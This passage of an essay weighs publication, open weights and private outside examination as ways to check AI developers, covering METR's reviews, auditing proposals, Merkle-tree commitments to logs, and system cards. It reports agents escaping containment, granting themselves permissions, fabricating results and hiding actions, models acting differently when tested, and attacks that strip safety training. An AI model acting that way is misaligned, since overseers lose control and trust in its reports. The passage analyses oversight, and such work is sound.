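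- Scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson searched the training text to investigate how models reason about drug names.

The Arb study is the most relevant to development logs. A company could report a rising test score in good faith without knowing that reworded test questions had slipped into its training data. Its log would then contain the same false claim as its advertising, and only someone who could search the data could tell. The other two examples are good reasons to want open models, but they are mostly about how language models work and have less to do with whether the public should trust a particular developer. Ai2 also has an interest in arguing for openness, since openness distinguishes it from larger laboratories.

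Many models that people call open come with much less than Olmo. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents for 41 releases against 24 points about pretraining, the first and largest phase of training. The 14 fully open releases met 16.07 points on average, and the 27 that offered little more than weights met 5.19. Some of this gap comes from how the releases were grouped, because access to code and data helped decide which group each belonged to. Still, none of the 27 gave access to the training code. No release in either group fully documented the overlap between its training data and its tests, though outsiders can check for it themselves if they have the data, as Arb did.

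Documentation also got thinner over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, and the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's first three releases each met six points, and its latest met three. A company can therefore keep releasing weights while telling the public less about how it made them.

### What auditors can do with weights

In 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models could do little more than send them requests. Casper and colleagues explained what this limited access prevented. Someone who can only query a model has to guess which inputs will make it misbehave. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would push the model towards a harmful answer, make the change and repeat. This finds failures that people would almost never find by guessing, including some triggered by prompts that look like gibberish.

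An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training may only hide dangerous capabilities without removing them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. An auditor who does this learns what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

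Weights can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent, which queries rarely do. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Even if she finds no pandering in hundreds of answers, she may have asked the wrong questions. With the weights, she can test whether the model's internal signals differ between users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If she finds no difference, the model is probably not representing users' politics, so it is unlikely to pander. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

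AI companies have disputed that outsiders need this much access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as checking outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It may be true of performance in a narrow sense, but the dispute over "Growth in a Time of Debt" suggests that it is not true of a company's claims about performance. Herndon knew for months that the published result did not match the public data, but he could not explain why until he had the working file.

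Even complete access to code and weights would not show what people knew and intended, or whether a manager had overruled a worried engineer. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet did not show why they had left out some years, and the Duke data did not show what Potti knew.

### Misuse, theft and rivals

Weights are useful to criminals for the same reasons they are useful to auditors. Anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't see this happen or take the weights back. Open weights can also make other companies' models easier to attack. Casper and colleagues note that people used open models to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private.

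Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military encryption system should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies this lesson to AI, arguing that hiding a flawed system does not remove the flaw and that outsiders who study the system can help fix it. The paper also concedes that secrecy can slow attackers down, and that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. For example, the Heartbleed bug, in software that protected much of the web's traffic, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

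The comparison works better for code than for weights. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it once a fix is ready, but a developer cannot fix copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Kerckhoffs also expected the users of a cipher to keep the key secret, though nothing else.

Another reason for companies to withhold code is that rivals would copy their methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, gives a rough estimate of how much computing power such methods save. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a laboratory that stole a year's worth of methods could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. Some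 methods might also make dangerous systems easier to build.

Methods are harder to guard than weights, because a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its staff remember its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways methods can leak, and say that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, urged laboratories to protect their methods years before their weights, and said a spy could pick them up at "any SF party". If that was true, rivals were already learning much of what the companies hoped to hide by withholding code.

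The argument about rivals also applies to detailed development logs. Engineers elsewhere could try the remedies in Meta's logbook because it described them precisely. A company that withholds its code to protect a method must also keep that method out of its log, and experts will often need the missing details to check the company's reasoning.

### The AI 2040 plan

Developers who release only weights publish the material that is easiest to misuse and withhold the code and records that would show how they made the model. AI 2040, a 2026 scenario with policy proposals, recommends the reverse. Its main proposal, Plan A, assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI development and need to check on each other. Under its preferred version, total research transparency, the public could immediately see almost all the algorithms, code and documents of the leading AI projects. The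 weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centers. Outsiders could pay to run experiments there, even on half-trained models, but could not take a copy away.

To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan would limit all information leaving the research centers to about one megabyte per second. People would bid for shares of that capacity, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they took out. The limit would not be enough by itself, because someone with the whole capacity could take out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, in about 12 days. But such a buyer would be conspicuous, and everyone could inspect what had left.

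AI 2040 compares this with two more secretive arrangements and estimates how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under each of the three. The estimate for total transparency is about 67% rather than 100%, apparently because some progress consists of better datasets, which would stay private. Filtered transparency would keep the research behind a security barrier, with American and Chinese inspectors inside and edited reports for the public. About 47% would still leak, mainly because researchers would go in and out. Under algorithmic security, researchers would live on site and could not communicate with anyone outside, and about 14% would leak. A fourth proposal, to ban large-scale AI research altogether, would leave nothing new to leak.

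The writers call these estimates very rough and say they are not security experts, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if the comparison is even roughly right, hiding most of the research from the public would make a difference of only about 20 percentage points, and a project that wanted to do much better would have to confine its staff. AI companies today let their researchers go home at night and change jobs, so they probably cannot keep most of their methods secret for long either.

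In return for the leaks, the public would get better criticism of the developers. Today, most of the people who know enough to judge whether a new model is safe work for the company that built it, which gives them a conflict of interest. If the code and records were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes as Baggerly and Coombes did. Companies would also have less reason to race to develop new methods, because everyone would see them at once. The writers admit that secret projects would benefit from the leaks, and that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them.

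All this depends on the treaty, because under Plan A every leading project would have to open its records, and each would learn as much as it gave away. A company that opened its records alone today would give competitors its methods and get nothing back. The plan is therefore a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, but it gives little reason to criticize a single company for keeping its code private.

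### Rebuilding a method from its description

Withholding code protects a method only if other people can't rebuild it from what the company has written, and AI agents are making it easier to rebuild methods this way. Herndon could not rebuild the calculation in "Growth in a Time of Debt" from the text and the public data, but Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt much of the Duke analysis, partly by trial and error. For cisplatin, they had to work out which of 30 cell lines the Duke team had used and how it had labeled them. Their first guess reproduced 30 of the 45 genes. They then tried all 60 ways of changing the status of one cell line, kept the best result and repeated the search from there. After two rounds, they had reproduced 41 genes. This was laborious in 2009, but an AI agent can now write and run such a search in minutes.

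In 2025, OpenAI's PaperBench tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent scored 21%. Researchers with doctoral training scored about 41% on a few of the papers after 48 hours of work, so the text was often not enough for people either. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 score is now best read as a minimum.

If a company describes its work but withholds the code or data, how much that protects probably depends on the method. A new way to connect the parts of a model may fit in a paragraph, and a competent agent could turn that paragraph into working code. A company that publishes the paragraph has probably revealed the method, even if it withholds the code. A dataset that took a year to collect and clean is much harder to recreate from a description.

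A rebuilt version of the code is enough for a rival, who wants a method that works. An outside checker, however, needs to know what the company actually ran, including its mistakes. If an agent rebuilt the fictional company's test from its log, it would probably write a script that handled time-outs correctly, because the log would not describe the error. Someone who ran that script on the model might get a different result from the published 12 in 1,000 and realize that something was wrong but, like Herndon before he had the spreadsheet, not know what. As agents improve, withholding code will do less to hold back rivals, but it will still keep outsiders from locating the mistake unless the company lets someone inspect the code in private.

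## The case for outsiders checking the record without public release

An outside examiner is a person or body, independent of the developer, that gets private access to check the developer's claims. Suppose an examiner spends a week at the fictional company whose manager ignored the engineer's warning. She finds the line in the test script that counts a time-out as a refusal, the note of 2 March in the logbook, and the engineer's request in the staff's messages for a week to rerun the test. She publishes her findings that the figure of 12 harmful answers in 1,000 is unreliable and that the company knew this when it released the model. The public learns what it most needed to know, without rivals or criminals learning how to copy the model or get past its filter.

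People already rely on outsiders to check things they don't see themselves. Few shareholders want to read a company's ledgers, but they do want a competent accountant to have read them and found the totals right, and most diners feel the same way about restaurant kitchens. On this view, the public needs a reliable verdict on a developer more than it needs the files. If the company published everything, somebody would still have to read it, and the people best able to do so might take years to get round to it, just as the Heartbleed bug went unnoticed for years in public code.

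An examiner can also compare material that the public would only see separately. If she has both the log and the script, she can notice that a figure in the log doesn't fit the script and ask the engineer why.

However, the public then has to trust the examiner. This is an improvement only if the examiner is harder to fool than the public and has less reason than the company to mislead people. Most of the proposals below are attempts to meet those two conditions.

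### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, gives a detailed plan for such examinations. Several of its contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They therefore know the work well, but they also stand to gain if companies have to buy more of it.

Under the plan, auditors would check a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company as well as the model, because a model can do damage inside a company that never releases it, and even a safe model can be stolen. They would need to interview staff and see the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computers,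 and minutes of its decisions.

The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. *Frontier AI Auditing* places the best current practice at level 1 and recommends that level as the minimum for all frontier developers, defined as those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at that level see more private information, take less on trust and assess the company more broadly. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

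Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4, but the shareholder's kind of confidence, in which a stranger can accept the verdict and stop worrying, probably requires something close to level 4. At level 1, an auditor of the fictional company might well accept the test results without opening the script. Her report would still be useful, but readers would need to know it was level 1. The main benefit of the scale may be that it makes auditors disclose how much they took on trust.

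Audit reports also go out of date. If the fictional company retrains its filter in late March, an audit from early March no longer describes the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends publishing each finding with the conditions under which it holds, and treating it as expired when they change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as management, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

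### What METR wants to see

METR published its own list in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face. It concerns what outsiders would need to investigate an AI agent that had acted against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asks for four things:

- the ability to run every model involved, so that investigators can try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
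- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data, in which a language model looks for episodes that fit a written description.

The searches are the least familiar item and perhaps the most useful. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. If an agent cheated on some tasks and was still rewarded, training may have taught it to cheat. A transcript of the final incident wouldn't show this, but investigators could find out by searching the training records and counting how often similar cheating had happened.

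METR would also like investigators to be able to remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. Meta's engineers could not afford this experiment when they wanted to know which of their fixes for OPT-175B had worked. It is still expensive and would be hard to demand after every incident. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

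Two of the four items on the list involve experiments or searches that the company may never have carried out. An investigator could therefore find things that no employee knew and that no one could learn by reading the company's files, however complete.

METR staff have already done some work of this kind. METR's *Updates* describes how one of them spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR reported the same result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with one from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Neither company could have put these weaknesses in a development log, because neither knew about them.

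### The Frontier Risk Report

In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it private information, including how they used those models themselves. METR published the results in May as its Frontier Risk Report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents working inside the four companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, some agents broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them, some gave themselves extra permissions, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

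This is good evidence that private access can produce public criticism. The companies gave access voluntarily, and the resulting report still included a finding that any of them would have had reason to leave out of its own publications. The report also covered four rivals together, which none of them could have done alone because they would be unlikely to show one another their unreleased models.

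The number 44 is harder to interpret because it depends on what the companies noticed, recorded and passed on, so it does not show how common such behavior is. A company that monitored its agents carefully would have more incidents to hand over than one that did not. Other developers did not take part, and a voluntary exercise may well attract the companies with the least to hide.

METR has since run a second exercise, from August to October, and lists both in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. If a developer joined one round and declined the next, people would ask why. If the exercise becomes regular, this pressure to keep taking part may influence developers more than any single report.

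### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the first report, from 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the draft both with and without its redactions. A reviewer with both versions can judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind, which someone with only the public version cannot do.

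In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR mainly doubted Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior, because the model might have recognized that it was being tested and behaved better, and because METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

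The May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, because it was small, its questions were too coarse and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

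That is almost the same mistake as counting a time-out as a refusal. One survey answer matters much less than 58 untested requests, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic did it on purpose. Readers of the summary could not have noticed the mistake, but an outsider with private access did and said so publicly.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It explained that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but that its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model was automating a major field of research had persuaded it. A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have been accurate but badly misleading. The public needs an examiner's reasons as well as her verdict, because without them it has to trust her as blindly as it would the company she examined.

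An outside reviewer may not be able to publish all of her reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a survey. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave such evidence out of its report. But it tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its own conclusions, so readers at least know that its judgment rests partly on evidence they can't read.

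METR also handles corrections well. It reviewed both Anthropic's original texts and the revised ones, published both reviews, and advised people to read the review of the original. If the first review weren't published, a company could fix whatever the reviewer had criticized and publish its report with a clean review attached, and readers wouldn't learn how good the work had been before the review.

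### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to some:

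| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety team of its own staff | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review compliance | January 2027 |

This may turn out to be a victory for people who want outside examiners, but the companies have promised very little so far. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December, before an auditor has read anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White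 House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety", which leaves open what the auditor may see and whether the public will ever hear the results.

Some auditors have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor wants rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both have a commercial interest, since established firms tend to gain from rules that keep newcomers out, but they are right about the incentives. A company that can satisfy the accord with any auditor has little reason to hire a thorough, expensive one.

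### Who chooses and pays the examiner

The standard warning about outside auditors comes from accounting. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. In 2002, the US Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish bad ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

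Under these measures, the company still pays the auditor and usually chooses it. The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants polluted less.

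The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one helped most. Measuring smoke is also much simpler than judging an AI company, and the repeated measurements may have worked only because there was a right answer to compare them with. Still, the experiment found a large effect, which suggests that a rule about who assigns and pays auditors would achieve more than a code of ethics.

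Anthropic has proposed something similar. According to The Decoder, its plan for regulation would require each of the largest developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company, presumably other than being paid for the evaluation. The more valuable part of the plan is a system for rating and assigning evaluators, which would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

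METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it describes as significant. Refusing their money removes much of the financial conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Under voluntary arrangements, a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one, and a reviewer who knows this may unintentionally soften its criticism. METR does not appear to have done so in its May 2026 review, but only a legal right of access would remove the risk.

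People also disagree about who counts as independent. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A reader who distrusts that movement will not be reassured to hear that an evaluator takes no money from AI companies. Several examiners with different sympathies would help. METR alone produced the Frontier Risk Report and all the reviews described above, so the public will probably miss any problem that METR overlooks.

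Badly designed audits could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that they might protect companies more than they protect people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to change how employers behave. An employer whose behavior hasn't changed can still truthfully advertise that it has complied.

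### What the examiner sees and what the company cuts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko put the idea to several specialists in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and they had strong objections.

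Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, because auditors can't assess work they don't understand. But he fears that auditors who work in the building and join the Friday drinks would come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

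The two halves of this complaint are in tension, because an auditor who needs long conversations with engineers will get to know them. The usual answer is to rotate auditors. They could also send their drafts to colleagues who have never visited the company. Neither measure would work perfectly, but an auditor who likes the engineers and has read the logbook is surely still more useful than a stranger who hasn't read it.

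A newer problem is that the model may behave differently for an examiner. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an examiner can't easily tell when a model is treating her differently. She can partly get around this by reading transcripts of ordinary work from before she arrived, which is another reason for METR to ask for them.

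Redaction worries critics most. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to withhold things has already lost the argument on safety. Edwards expects that political and commercial interests will determine what gets cut. Their concern is understandable because unfavorable details can also be proprietary, strictly speaking, such as the line of code that counts time-outs as refusals or the fact that the filter had seen few German examples.

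The examiner has read the passages the company removed and can tell the public whether they matter. METR did this when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It stated, in the text that beSpacific (2026) reproduces, that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions "except where explicitly noted". Being able to make such a statement gives the examiner leverage over the company, because she can write that the cuts were important and decline to say more. This works only if the contract protects her right to make the statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes sending the full text to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, so that somebody with power over the company reads the parts the public can't.

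Giving outsiders access also creates some risk of leaks. The risk is much smaller than that of publishing the files, but it still calls for care. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Examiners can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises and taking no copies.

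### Committing to a record without publishing it

An examiner who arrives in June to review a decision made in March has to ask whether anyone has edited the log since. The company can use a hash commitment to settle this without publishing the log.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody is known to have found two texts with the same SHA-256 code, or a practical way to recover an unknown text from its code.

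Suppose that by midnight on 2 March the fictional company's logbook has eight entries, and that the note about the 58 time-outs is entry 6. The company's software gives each entry a number and a salt, a long string of random characters, then hashes the number, salt and text together. Without the salt, a rival who suspected that an entry contained only a result out of 1,000 could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which hash matched.

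The software joins the first two of the eight codes, H1 and H2, and hashes the pair to get H12. It does the same with the rest to get H34, H56 and H78. It then hashes those in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, and hashes these two together. The result is the root of a Merkle tree, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s. The company publishes only the root, 32 bytes that reveal nothing about the contents but depend on every character of all eight entries.

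In June, the company shows someone entry 6. That person can check it as follows:

| The company hands over | The checker calculates |
|---|---|
| Entry 6, with its number and salt | H6 |
| H5 | H56, from H5 and H6 |
| H78 | H5678, from H56 and H78 |
| H1234 | The root, from H1234 and H5678 |

If the answer matches the root from March, nobody has altered entry 6 since. Deleting the sentence about the time-outs, for example, would have changed the answer. The checker needed only three codes besides the entry and its salt, and learned nothing about what the other seven entries contained. Each doubling of the log adds one code, so the company needs 20 codes to prove that one entry among 1,048,576 is unaltered. Those codes take up 640 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph.

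The company has to publish the root somewhere it can't later edit. In 1995, a company called Surety began printing one each week in the classified notices of *The New York Times*, where any library could keep a copy. The company keeping the log also has to publish roots often, because a root shows that a text existed by the day the root appeared, but not how long before. A company that published a single root on 31 December could have written the whole year's log that morning, with any dates it liked. If it published a root every night, nobody could write the entry for 2 March after the complaints of 19 March.

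Because the entries are numbered, an examiner can see gaps. If the company shows her entries 1 to 5, 7 and 8, she knows that entry 6 exists and can ask for it. The company may say that it has lost the text, which can't be recovered from the code, but she can still report the gap. The investigation of the STAP notebooks shows how much that could count against the company.

Numbering also prevents a trick with forecasts. On 3 March, a dishonest company could write one entry predicting fewer than 20 complaints and another predicting more than 20, then later show the public only the one that came true. That entry would pass the check because it is old and unaltered. Only someone who had read the whole log would find the other forecast. The commitment therefore works best with an examiner, who can confirm that the log she read matches the published root and has no missing numbers.

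None of this ensures that an entry is true. If the engineer had written that no requests timed out, the tree would have preserved that false statement unchanged. The tree also can't show that the company logged everything. If the engineer had told the manager about the time-outs in person and neither had written it down, there would be no gap in the entry numbers to reveal the omission. The company could also keep a second, secret log.

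An examiner can look for unlogged work by comparing the log with records that are harder to fake. Training and testing use a lot of computing time, and a company that rents its machines gets a bill from the supplier. If the bill shows 900 hours in February and the logged runs account for 700, she can ask about the other 200. This is one reason the records of computer use listed in *Frontier AI Auditing* are valuable. They would not help her with the conversation in the corridor, for which she would have to interview the engineer and rely on the engineer's honesty.

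### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Some people would settle for published reasons from AI companies, some insist on code or weights, and some would send in an examiner. All three groups may want the same thing from the companies. They differ partly because they expect different things from the records and from the people who read them.

They make different assumptions about how complete the records are. If companies write down most of what matters, an examiner could reconstruct a decision in a week, and the public might learn a good deal even from an edited log. If important choices mostly happen in conversation, or in single lines of code that nobody thinks of as choices, an examiner who reads everything will still have only a partial account, and the code becomes more important.

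People also disagree about whether private examination makes staff more candid. Its supporters often assume that staff write more frankly when the public won't see their notes. But an engineer who expects an examiner to read her notes, or a court to demand them, may choose her words just as carefully as she would for the public. In that case, private examination would have less of an advantage over publication than its supporters assume.

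How often the public needs examiners depends on how much outsiders can check themselves. It may rarely need them if the important claims are mostly test results that outsiders can repeat, but it will need them all the time if those claims are mostly about what the company knew or considered.

Finally, if good writing is enough to win readers' trust, publishing the reasoning could leave them worse off, and an auditor's verdict would be safer. But readers may trust the word "audited" just as readily, without asking who chose the auditor or what she was allowed to read.

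## What model cards and system cards record

Most companies that release a new AI model publish a model card or a system card, but not their engineers' notes or an examiner's findings. These cards are the closest thing to a development log that most of the public will ever see. Tens of thousands of them exist, so researchers have been able to count what developers put in and leave out.

### From two pages to two hundred

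In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are conditions that might change how well a model works, such as the lighting in a photograph or the age of the person in it. One of their sample cards, for a model that detects smiles, lists separate error rates for older and younger men and women.

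The format suits someone who wants to know whether a model will work for their purposes. It has no heading for the options the developer rejected or the developer's reasons for releasing the model. The fictional company could fill in all nine headings honestly without mentioning the six weeks of retraining.

The leading companies now issue much longer system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, was about 60 pages long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the sections of Anthropic's next card, which cover biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and the welfare of the model.

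The extra pages mostly cover how the model behaves, with much less on how the company made it. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the system card as lengthy but lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest public models of autumn 2026, contains several kinds of information. The result in the table comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* of the card, and the other entries come from the card itself.

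| Kind of content | Example |
|---|---|
| Result | In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Decision | OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment whenever it uses tools for outside customers, at a significant cost in computing power |
| Reason | Monitoring shows OpenAI how the model behaves, which helps it improve later models, and adds a layer of protection |
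| Admitted weakness | Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI deserves credit for the admission, which should also change how readers interpret the result. If Astra's misbehavior is harder to detect, the model may have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more. OpenAI may have good evidence against this explanation, but outsiders can't repeat the simulation because the tasks came from inside the company, and only someone with the transcripts could check what the monitor missed. OpenAI also acknowledges that its tests are limited because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

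Readers can learn from the card why OpenAI added the monitoring, but it is harder to learn why a company released a model when it did. Anthropic, for example, releases one model in two forms: Fable, which has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which approved organizations can apply to use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to all users. That is a reason to think the release acceptable, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic released the model in November instead of testing it until January.

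In system cards, companies generally argue that a release is safe enough. They seldom discuss a rival's launch date, the revenue at stake or the employees who wanted to wait. Companies publish a card once they have decided to release the model. If they decide against a release, there is usually no card, so the public learns of few cases in which a company held a model back out of caution.

### Admitted mistakes and missing cards

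When companies use system cards to admit their own mistakes, rather than weaknesses in a model, the mistakes are often in the card itself. A day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, it removed a quotation by an older model that it had attributed to the new one. It also corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

Anthropic lists revisions at the front of its cards. The list was especially useful in June, when Anthropic changed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the model's card. The safeguard covered the use of the model to develop other advanced models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described a different safeguard, so readers know to look for that version if they want the original reasoning. Without the list, they would have assumed that the current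 safeguard had been there from the start.

Anthropic also disclosed an embarrassing training mistake in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic had accidentally left out a dataset meant to prevent this, and restoring it largely solved the problem.

Nobody could have learned this by studying the finished model, because Anthropic had dealt with the fault by then. The mistake was fairly easy to admit, though, since Anthropic could announce the fix at the same time. A company that discovered such an omission after selling the model for six months would find the admission much harder to publish.

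Companies sometimes publish cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining that the March release had been experimental. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. Both explanations depended on labels the companies had chosen, and calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental did not change the risks to people who used it in those three weeks.

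### Audits of the cards

Most model cards come from much smaller developers than these. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared what experts on AI ethics recommend with what developers write. They compiled a list of 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies and ten model cards, and noted which sources covered each. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. The 2019 format covers 20 of the 43 requirements, and the five praised cards together covered 13.

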